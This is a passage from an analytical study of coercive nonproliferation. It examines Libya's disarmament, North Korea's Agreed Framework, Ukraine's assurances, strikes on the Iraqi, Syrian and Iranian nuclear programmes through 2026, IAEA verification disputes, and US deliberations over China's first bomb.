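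In October American and British officials intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. They removed the parts, kept the seizure secret and told Libya's intelligence chief what they had found. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of American and British specialists. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the programme with the official who ran it. Pauly argues that these disclosures reassured Gaddafi as well as pressuring him. He would reveal less by confessing to what the Americans and British already knew, and if the Americans had wanted a pretext for war, they would have publicised the seizure. The negotiators also kept the talks from Israel and from John Bolton, a State Department official who favoured a harder line.

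On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and accept international inspection. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

### Did the Iraq war persuade Gaddafi?

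President Bush and Vice President Cheney said the Iraq war had persuaded Libya to give up its weapons programmes, and Cheney stressed that Gaddafi came forward five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with Libya's decision. Martin Indyk, who led the talks with Libya under President Clinton, wrote that Libya had offered at the first meeting, in May 1999, to end the programmes.

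Saddam's capture is weak evidence for Cheney's view. Libyan officials had already handed over their warhead designs by 12 December, the day before soldiers found Saddam. According to Pauly, the capture nearly ruined the agreement because it made Gaddafi fear he would be next. Tony Blair had to phone him and promise that Britain and the United States would respond well if he was open about his weapons.

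The invasion itself is harder to dismiss, since Seif Gaddafi made his approach as American troops gathered near Iraq. But centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya six months after Baghdad fell, so the invasion had not stopped the programme. Indyk's account has a similar weakness, because Libya placed its largest order with Khan after supposedly offering to disarm.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They put more weight on sanctions and on Gaddafi siding, in the late 1990s, with advisers who wanted foreign investment. Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment that it could no longer buy, and the head of the national oil company said his staff had searched junkyards for parts. The invasion of Iraq probably hastened a deal that sanctions had already made attractive, but Gaddafi would not complete the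 deal until he believed he would survive it.

He was also giving up very little military strength, since Libya had only one working group of nine centrifuges and was short of trained scientists. In the example's terms, u was only slightly greater than v. Libya is therefore poor evidence that the same methods would persuade a government to surrender bombs it already had.

### The intervention of 2011

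In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and by mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. American, British and French forces began attacking two days later. The bombing continued as the rebels advanced. In October NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels captured and killed him.

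Britain had promised in a 2006 joint letter not to use force against Libya's territorial integrity or political independence. The United States had made no such written promise. Pauly finds that President Obama's senior advisers barely considered the 2003 bargain when they debated whether to intervene. A few junior officials warned that an attack might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the advisers who favoured intervention were more concerned with preventing a massacre and supporting democracy in the region.

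Their defenders can say that Libya traded its weapons for better relations, not for permission to kill its own citizens. But that distinction does little to reassure another ruler, who cannot know what new grounds for war a later president may find. Cebul and colleagues argue that assurances depend partly on a coercer's reputation for restraint. Bush and Blair had hoped that Libya's rewards would encourage other governments to disarm, but its ruler's death had the opposite effect. In an article on Common Dreams (2013), the news agency IPS reported that Iranian hard-liners were citing Libya as a reason to make no concessions in nuclear talks.

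After Gaddafi fell, the new government declared chemical weapons material that he had hidden from the OPCW. But Libya's nuclear disarmament has lasted, even though the pressure that produced it has ended and the government that accepted it is gone. Later Libyan governments, struggling to control their own country, have shown no sign of reviving the nuclear programme.

### North Korea's bargain and exit

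North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full safeguards agreement until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994, it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs.

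The Clinton administration sought sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected enormous casualties. In June former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze the programme. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

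North Korea promised to shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant and stop building two larger reactors, while inspectors watched. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and send 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. Washington also promised to work towards normal relations. The fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon in sealed canisters. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, and it would dismantle the old plants only at the end.

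The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But Republicans critical of the agreement won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile obtained enrichment technology from Khan. American diplomats confronted its officials about this in October, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and resumed separating plutonium. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

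North Korea may have bought the enrichment equipment as insurance against broken American promises, or because it had always intended to cheat. The purchases began before Bush named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, so his speech cannot explain them. The slow American deliveries are a more plausible motive, but a government determined to have a bomb would have behaved in much the same way. An honest government might have hedged because of the commitment problem, but that does not prove North Korea's government was honest.

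North Korea's statements about Libya need similar caution. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, its foreign ministry said the Americans had used promises of security and better relations to disarm the country before attacking it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, state media said Saddam and Gaddafi had fallen because they gave up their nuclear programmes. But North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall can only have confirmed its earlier decision or provided a convenient public justification for it.

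The comparison did affect diplomacy. In April 2018 Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. A senior North Korean official objected and threatened to reconsider a planned summit. Trump said he was not following that model, but suggested that North Korea could suffer Libya's fate if it refused a deal. He met Kim Jong Un in June, and their talks broke down the following February over how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for closing its Yongbyon nuclear complex. In 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

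### Ukraine's assurances

Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons without a threat of attack, although the United States made aid and good relations conditional on disarmament. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and financial help, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

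Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum had obliged the other signatories only to consult and, if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. American negotiators had deliberately used the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees". It's uncertain whether the warheads Ukraine gave up could have protected it, because Moscow controlled the launch codes and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make them usable. But a government deciding whether to disarm can see that one signatory broke its promise and that the others had no duty to fight.

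### Ways to make a promise believable

A third party can help by punishing a coercer that breaks its word. In the basic example, suppose this punishment would reduce the coercer's payoff from exploiting a disarmed target by another 0.1 a period. The coercer could then gain only 0.7 by fighting and might leave the target up to 0.3, which would raise the maximum value of yielding from 2.8 to 3.7.

However, few states can punish the United States, and those that could may not want to. The Soviet Union promised in 1981 to support Libya against foreign aggression, but it did not protect Libya from American bombing in 1986. Russia and China let the Security Council authorise force in Libya in 2011. In the IPS article on Common Dreams, an analyst said both governments felt deceived by what followed. A willing guarantor can also protect a target that cheats, as Russia protected Assad. The assurances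 that Annan and Mandela passed on probably worked because they covered only the conduct of one trial, which Libya could watch for itself.

Staged exchange reduces how much either side must trust the other at once. Powell describes Fearon's result that bargaining over a source of power need not lead to war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. The same is true in the example if the target disarms in six steps, each of which lowers its chance of winning by 0.05. The coercer can give it 0.75 for the first step, then 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, a total of 3.0. Each transfer just makes up for the strength the target loses and the period that has passed, so the target does no worse than by fighting, even if it receives nothing afterwards. If the first step lowered its chance by 0.1, the target would need 1.2 in return, which is more than the coercer can give in one period.

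Trading concessions in stages depends on both sides delivering at the same time and on disarmament being divisible into steps. A government can ship out centrifuges in batches, but it reveals a secret plant all at once. A long schedule also leaves time for a new government to take office and abandon the agreement, as happened when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The most difficult steps tend to come last, and North Korea's deal collapsed before the country had to account for the plutonium it had already produced.

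The coercer can also leave the target some defences. In the table, the target yields if its chance of winning after disarming is 0.15 rather than 0.10. Conventional weapons might provide that margin without allowing it to make a bomb, though a weak state may not be able to afford enough of them. Nuclear equipment that it could restart would be cheaper, but the target would then have its own commitment problem, because it could not prove to the coercer that it would never restart the equipment. North Korea kept its fuel rods sealed in canisters, which gave the Americans a reason to keep sending oil. After the oil stopped, it used plutonium from the rods to make bombs.

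## Bombing nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Iran

A government that cannot persuade a rival to give up its nuclear plants may bomb them instead. In Schelling's terms this is brute force, so it works without the rival having to believe a promise. Bombing can delay a programme, because reactors and enrichment plants take years to build, but it cannot put the programme under international control, which needs the target's cooperation. Even an attack that delays a bomb can therefore leave outsiders knowing less about the programme than before.

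### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq intended to use it to make nuclear bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and called on Israel to open its own nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors. Israel has not done so at Dimona, where it makes plutonium.

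Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war, gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the war easier.

But the raid may not be the reason Iraq had no bomb. French technicians were going to work at the reactor for years and IAEA inspectors would have visited it, so Iraq could not easily have made plutonium there unnoticed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before the raid but had no real weapons programme. Saddam Hussein started one afterwards. He released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to run it, and Jafar's teams turned to enriching uranium, which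 they could do in secret and without French help. The political scientist Dan Reiter cites figures showing that the staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid had mixed effects. Enrichment was slower and more difficult for Iraq than plutonium, and the programme's managers wasted a lot of time and money. Still, by 1990 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. The raid had also left Iraq's French reactor fuel intact, about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam's engineers planned to use it in a crash programme to build a bomb.

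A little arithmetic shows how an attack can delay a programme and still make a bomb more likely. Let k be the chance that a government commits itself to building a bomb, and z the chance that a committed government succeeds within ten years. The chance of a bomb in that time is

kz

Suppose k is 0.3 and z is 0.6 before an attack, so the chance of a bomb is 0.18. If the attack cuts z to 0.4 but raises k to 0.9, the chance doubles to 0.36. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. But anyone who credits the raid with the whole delay assumes it had no effect on k.

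Bombing did not end Iraq's programme in 1991 either. According to the US Air Force's survey of the war, American planners began with two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty nuclear sites. The inspectors, working in a defeated country under sanctions, found most of the programme and supervised its destruction.

### Syria's secret reactor

Israel's attack on Syria in 2007 is the best case for force. That spring Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building near the Euphrates, in Syria's eastern desert. They showed a reactor of the type North Korea used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant to separate plutonium and no work on warheads, so Bush declined and suggested exposing the reactor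 through diplomacy. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before it had begun operating.

Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor. It had depended on North Korean help and had put its effort into a single plant, so it could not easily replace what it lost. The attack could hardly have made Syria more determined, since a government that secretly builds a plutonium reactor far from any power line is probably already committed. In the arithmetic above, k was near 1 before the raid, and the bombing cut z to almost zero.

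Israel also did not officially admit the raid until 2018, which allowed President Assad to pretend that he had lost nothing that called for retaliation. Supporters of the raid add that Islamic State fighters captured the area in 2014 and might otherwise have found a reactor there. But the Syrian army might equally have shut the reactor down by then or defended it more heavily.

Even this success did not bring Syria's nuclear programme under international control. Assad's government cleared the site and put up a new building. It let IAEA inspectors in once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria kept inspectors away from three other suspected sites for years. When inspectors took samples in 2024, they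 found uranium particles at one of these sites. In 2025, after Assad's fall, the new government promised to cooperate with the investigation.

### Research on earlier attacks

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and considered whether each had increased the time the target needed to build a bomb. The wartime cases include Allied attacks on the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to German researchers, and Iranian and Iraqi attacks on each other's unfinished reactors during their war in the 1980s. The best-known peacetime cases are Osirak and Syria.

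Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks sometimes delayed a programme, but usually not by much. An attack does the most damage when the programme depends on a few plants for its bomb material, the attacker knows where they are, and the target cannot rebuild without foreign suppliers. Kreps and Fuhrmann doubted that Iran met these conditions. By 2011 Iran had trained its own engineers, made its own centrifuges and put some of them under a mountain.

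Their evidence is unavoidably thin. There have been few such attacks, several of them on Iraq, and each judgement about delay depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the attack. In an earlier statistical article, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states mostly attack, or seriously consider attacking, the programmes of governments with which they have fought before and whose interests differ sharply from their own. Such governments may be unusually determined to have a bomb. If so, a simple comparison of attacked and unattacked programmes would make bombing look less effective than it is.

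### The deal of 2015

In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions when it did not. The United States and Israel sabotaged centrifuges with a computer virus, Stuxnet, and assassins killed several Iranian scientists. In 2012 European governments stopped buying Iranian oil, while American sanctions discouraged other customers.

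The pressure hurt Iran badly, but its programme grew throughout, from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. Negotiations moved forward after the Obama administration let Iranian officials know that an agreement could allow Iran to keep some enrichment, which meant Iran would lose less by complying. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany.

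| Matter | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, the plant under a mountain | Enriching | No uranium on site | 15 years |
| Arak heavy-water reactor | Under construction | Core filled with concrete, new design | No further heavy-water reactors for 15 years |
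| Centrifuge workshops | No regular inspection | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | No regular inspection | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Under these limits, Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran also agreed to apply the additional protocol, and inspectors who wanted to visit a suspicious site could expect a decision within 24 days.

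In return, Iran got relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, ended the earlier UN sanctions resolutions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The resolution would expire ten years after the deal's formal adoption. Until then, any of the other signatories could bring the UN sanctions back, and Russia and China could not veto their return. The deal had no comparable penalty for any of those signatories that stopped providing relief.

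### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the most important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported abroad. He restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that bought Iranian oil, and demanded a broader agreement.

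Iran stayed within the limits for a year, then gradually exceeded them. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent, for which it had no convincing civilian need. By then it had also withdrawn much of the inspectors' access. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not visited its centrifuge workshops since.

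Trump's critics blame the withdrawal for Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium, and the order of events supports them. His defenders answer that Iran could have legally built a large enrichment industry in the 2030s. That is true, but inspectors would have been watching it, and the American government would have had more than a decade to negotiate an extension. The episode illustrates the commitment problem, because Iran had shipped out about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium and poured concrete into a reactor core, and the next American president still reimposed sanctions.

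The sanctions did not bring Iran to a broader agreement. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 275 kilograms in February 2025 to 409 in May, while Iran was negotiating with the second Trump administration. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb and that its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one.

### The strikes of June 2025

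On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later.

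Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities continued until 24 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, using its heaviest conventional bombs against the underground halls. Reuters reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants other than the new one at Isfahan.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, leaked within days, that they had delayed it by only a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was closer to two years. These estimates differed partly because nobody outside Iran knew what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a government that still has such material can finish with a much smaller plant than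 it needed to start.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran allowed about a dozen inspections at undamaged sites over the following months but none at the bombed plants. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites the agency's finding that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement.

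Western governments then increased the pressure. Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions at the end of September, a few weeks before their right to do so expired. Russia and China deny that the three countries had that right. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement had ended. Iran's ambassador in Vienna had told the board that the attacks had caused the situation the board was complaining about (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

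In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran replied that continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Meanwhile, satellite pictures showed vehicles moving regularly near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. An inspector could have found out in a day what the pictures left unclear, which was whether the vehicles were there to recover the uranium, seal the entrances or do something unrelated.

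### War in 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

Press accounts differ on whether the attackers hit nuclear sites a second time, because many describe only the damage of June 2025. The IAEA has confirmed, mostly from satellite pictures, that they did. By 3 March the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz were damaged, and Iran reported further attacks on that site during the month. Iran also reported four attacks on the grounds of the Bushehr nuclear power station, where one damaged structure stood about 350 metres from the reactor. On 29 March the agency saw severe damage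 to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which Iran said had been attacked two days before.

These attacks added to the delay, but less than those of 2025. The Natanz plant was already out of action, and a heavy-water plant does not hold or make nuclear material. The agency recorded no new damage to the Isfahan tunnels in its account of those weeks.

The two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April. By then Iran was restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Later that month the United States began blockading Iranian ports to make Iran lift the restrictions. The bargaining that followed was as much about oil and shipping as about uranium.

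### The June memorandum

In June 2026 the two governments agreed on a 14-point memorandum, which Treene, Liptak and Salem reproduce in full in *US releases official agreement with Iran*. Accounts of the signing conflict. Treene and colleagues cite an American official who said that Trump, Vice President Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament had signed it digitally on Sunday 14 June, with a ceremony to follow on the 19th. According to the IAEA's November report, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 17 June.

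Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments also agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by "down-blending" it on Iranian soil under IAEA supervision. Down-blending means mixing enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium to lower the share of uranium-235. To bring 440 kilograms at 60 per cent down to the 4.5 per cent that a power reactor uses, Iran would have to mix in about 6.4 tonnes of natural uranium. Iran could then keep the material, which it refused to send abroad, but would have to repeat a great deal of enrichment to reach weapons grade again.

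Under the memorandum, the IAEA would supervise the down-blending, but no clause required Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed plants, account for its centrifuges or apply the additional protocol. The memorandum left the question of whether Iran could go on enriching uranium to future talks. American officials said Iran had privately made further nuclear commitments, which nobody outside the talks could check.

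The order of steps also favoured Iran. The United States had to begin lifting the blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and start releasing frozen funds before negotiations on the nuclear clauses began. Iran had to let ships through the strait and keep its nuclear programme as it was. Both governments promised not to attack or threaten each other. They gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal and could extend the deadline by mutual consent.

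The 60 days, counted from 17 June, would have ended on 16 August, but the memorandum collapsed before an extension was needed. Trump declared it over on 8 July, according to Tabnak, and the United States restored the blockade on 14 July, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). Tabnak also reports that on 19 July Iran's deputy foreign minister said the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and Iran was taking countermeasures. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over Hormuz and reports that by late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the original terms.

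The memorandum thus failed over shipping before anyone could test its nuclear clauses. But it shows that after two bombing campaigns Iran was still willing to discuss diluting its most dangerous uranium under supervision, in exchange for an end to the war and a great deal of money. It also shows that a written promise not to attack meant little to either side after a few weeks.

### What inspectors knew before and after

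On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, as it had done in 2006 (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The referral did not reopen the plants to inspectors, and by mid-November the agency had gone almost a year and a half without seeing the uranium that had worried it most.

| Matter | On 12–13 June 2025 | In November 2026 |
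|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60 per cent | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg by the agency's estimate | Amount and location unverified |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Working, with inspectors visiting | Destroyed or badly damaged, no access |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared, first visit planned for the next day | Exact location and contents unknown |
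| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |
| Wider searches under the additional protocol | None since February 2021 | None |
| Sites inspectors could enter | Declared nuclear facilities | Bushehr power station |

The 8 kilograms that inspectors had not verified were estimated from the plants' operating records. At 60 per cent enrichment, the full 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms per bomb for planning, so this is enough for ten bombs. Grossi gave the same figure in an interview quoted in PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, and added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

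Inspectors at Bushehr learn almost nothing about the bombed plants or the missing uranium, because the reactor burns low-enriched fuel from Russia. Some press reports have understated even this access. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes a single visit to Iran since the strikes of 2025, but IAEA reports record inspections at Bushehr in June, September and October 2026.

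The bombing caused only some of the inspectors' ignorance about Iran's programme. They had been out of the centrifuge workshops for more than four years when the first bombs fell, so they did not know how many spare machines Iran had. Because of the strikes, they also lost the knowledge they still had, including the amount and location of nearly all the uranium closest to weapons grade.

### The attackers' case

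The American and Israeli governments can argue that they destroyed what mattered. In June 2025 Iran had three working enrichment plants and enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for ten bombs, and it could have made weapons-grade material for the first within a week or two. Inspectors might have detected this, but they could not have stopped it. In November 2026 Iran had no known working enrichment plant and no known bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that, as of October, Grossi had seen no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

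This is a serious argument, and the strikes have probably bought time. Iranian leaders may also have learned from them that another enrichment plant would bring another attack. But the absence of a known bomb is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025, because inspectors would no longer be able to find one. Satellites show trucks, tunnels and construction above ground, but they might not show a few hundred centrifuges in an ordinary building, or in the Isfahan plant that inspectors have never entered.

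Iran was also a different kind of target from Syria. It had several plants, spare centrifuge parts, its own factories and thousands of trained people, and, as in Iraq in 1981, the material already suitable for a bomb may have survived. The strikes lowered z, but they may have raised k. Khamenei had forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds for two decades. Outsiders have long disputed how sincere he was, but his successors have seen a country attacked twice when it had uranium for a bomb but had not built one. They may also have concluded that any attempt to build one would lead to a third attack, and no public evidence shows which fear weighs more with them.

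The attackers also cannot easily tell when to stop. If inspectors had counted Iran's uranium after the June 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel could have checked their fears against the amount that remained. Without that count, any vehicle near a tunnel could prompt another strike, which would give Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

### Iran's argument about targeting

Iran's mission in Vienna claimed on 18 November that attackers could use information gathered by inspectors to target their strikes, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), which rejects the claim. Iran had told the agency in a letter of 3 November, summarised by Tabnak, that Trump's public threats against its nuclear facilities had removed the conditions for safe and complete safeguards. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the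 agency could not demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The transparency-security trade-off of 1946 applies here too, this time after an actual air campaign. An inspector who found the 60 per cent uranium would report its location to an agency whose board includes the United States, which has bombed Iranian nuclear sites twice. The fear that inspections could guide further strikes also has some basis in Iraq's experience with UNSCOM, through which American officials gathered intelligence. In the terms of the earlier section, the attacks raised A, the least inspection that would reassure the West, because so much was now missing. They also lowered S, the most inspection that Iran could safely allow, so any gap that existed between the two before the strikes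 is now wider.

In an editorial hostile to Iran, *The Jewish Press* replies that no clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty suspends inspections until the IAEA issues a political statement, and that a government with nothing to hide would protect itself best by letting inspectors confirm it. The legal point is sound, and Grossi has repeatedly told Iran that it cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. The practical point is harder to accept, because inspectors were still visiting Natanz and Fordow in June 2025 and their presence in the country did not prevent the attack.

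Iran has refused much more than its argument justifies, though. The location of the Tehran research reactor has been known since the 1960s, so an inspection there would give a bomber little new information, but Tabnak shows that Iran ignored repeated notices of inspections there. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant at an office in Tehran rather than at the site, and Iran did not agree to that either. It seems to be withholding access partly to protect the uranium and partly because access is one of the few things it has left to trade.

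### The deadlock

At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Grossi took a softer line, asking Iran for gradual, technical steps that would let inspectors return. He had told the Security Council in October that a revised Cairo agreement could help, and that the agency would consider Iran's legitimate security concerns.

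Such steps might begin with the undamaged sites, where Iran risks least. They would not yield the enriched uranium, which Iran has tied to the end of the war. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors would not enter the damaged facilities until the fighting had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met. Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

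Araghchi said on 20 November that Iran wanted "an agreement that would ensure there was no further war", and guarantees that Washington was serious. Trump said that Iran wanted a deal but not one he could accept (Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). The United States has most trouble giving guarantees of this kind because of its record. It left the 2015 deal, joined Israel's bombing campaign in June 2025 a week after a round of talks had been due, attacked again two days after the Geneva meeting of February 2026, and dropped the June memorandum within a month. American officials also have little reason to trust Iran, which had undeclared sites, enriched uranium to 60 per cent and laid mines in the strait.

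Iran was still under severe pressure at the beginning of December, with the blockade in force. Soha, citing Al Jazeera, put annual inflation in October at 89 per cent. Iran offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met seven conditions, including an end to the blockade and sanctions. It would then discuss its nuclear programme. On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war* (2026)). Qatari mediators said the same day that they were still trying to restart the talks.

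## Arms competition and agreement between great powers

Attacking a great power is far more dangerous than bombing Iran's nuclear plants, which the United States could do without putting its own cities at risk. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China, which did not yet have the bomb but had fought the American army to a stalemate in Korea a decade earlier. They decided against it. Much of the later pressure between great powers came from building weapons that a rival might make concessions to have removed.

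### China's first bomb

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over Quemoy and a neighbouring island group. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show how much the programme worried President Kennedy. He told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a treaty against nuclear testing was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb.

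The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might induce China to sign such a treaty. In April the chiefs listed options including trade, a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air strikes on the nuclear plants and even a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised against open force. He wrote that nothing guaranteed China would keep to a treaty it signed under pressure.

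LeMay thought Soviet help could decide whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling, so Kennedy hoped for a joint approach. He was even willing to consider giving up the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet to which Moscow objected. In June, William Foster, director of the American disarmament agency, mentioned an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) calls this "an unusual form of arms control".

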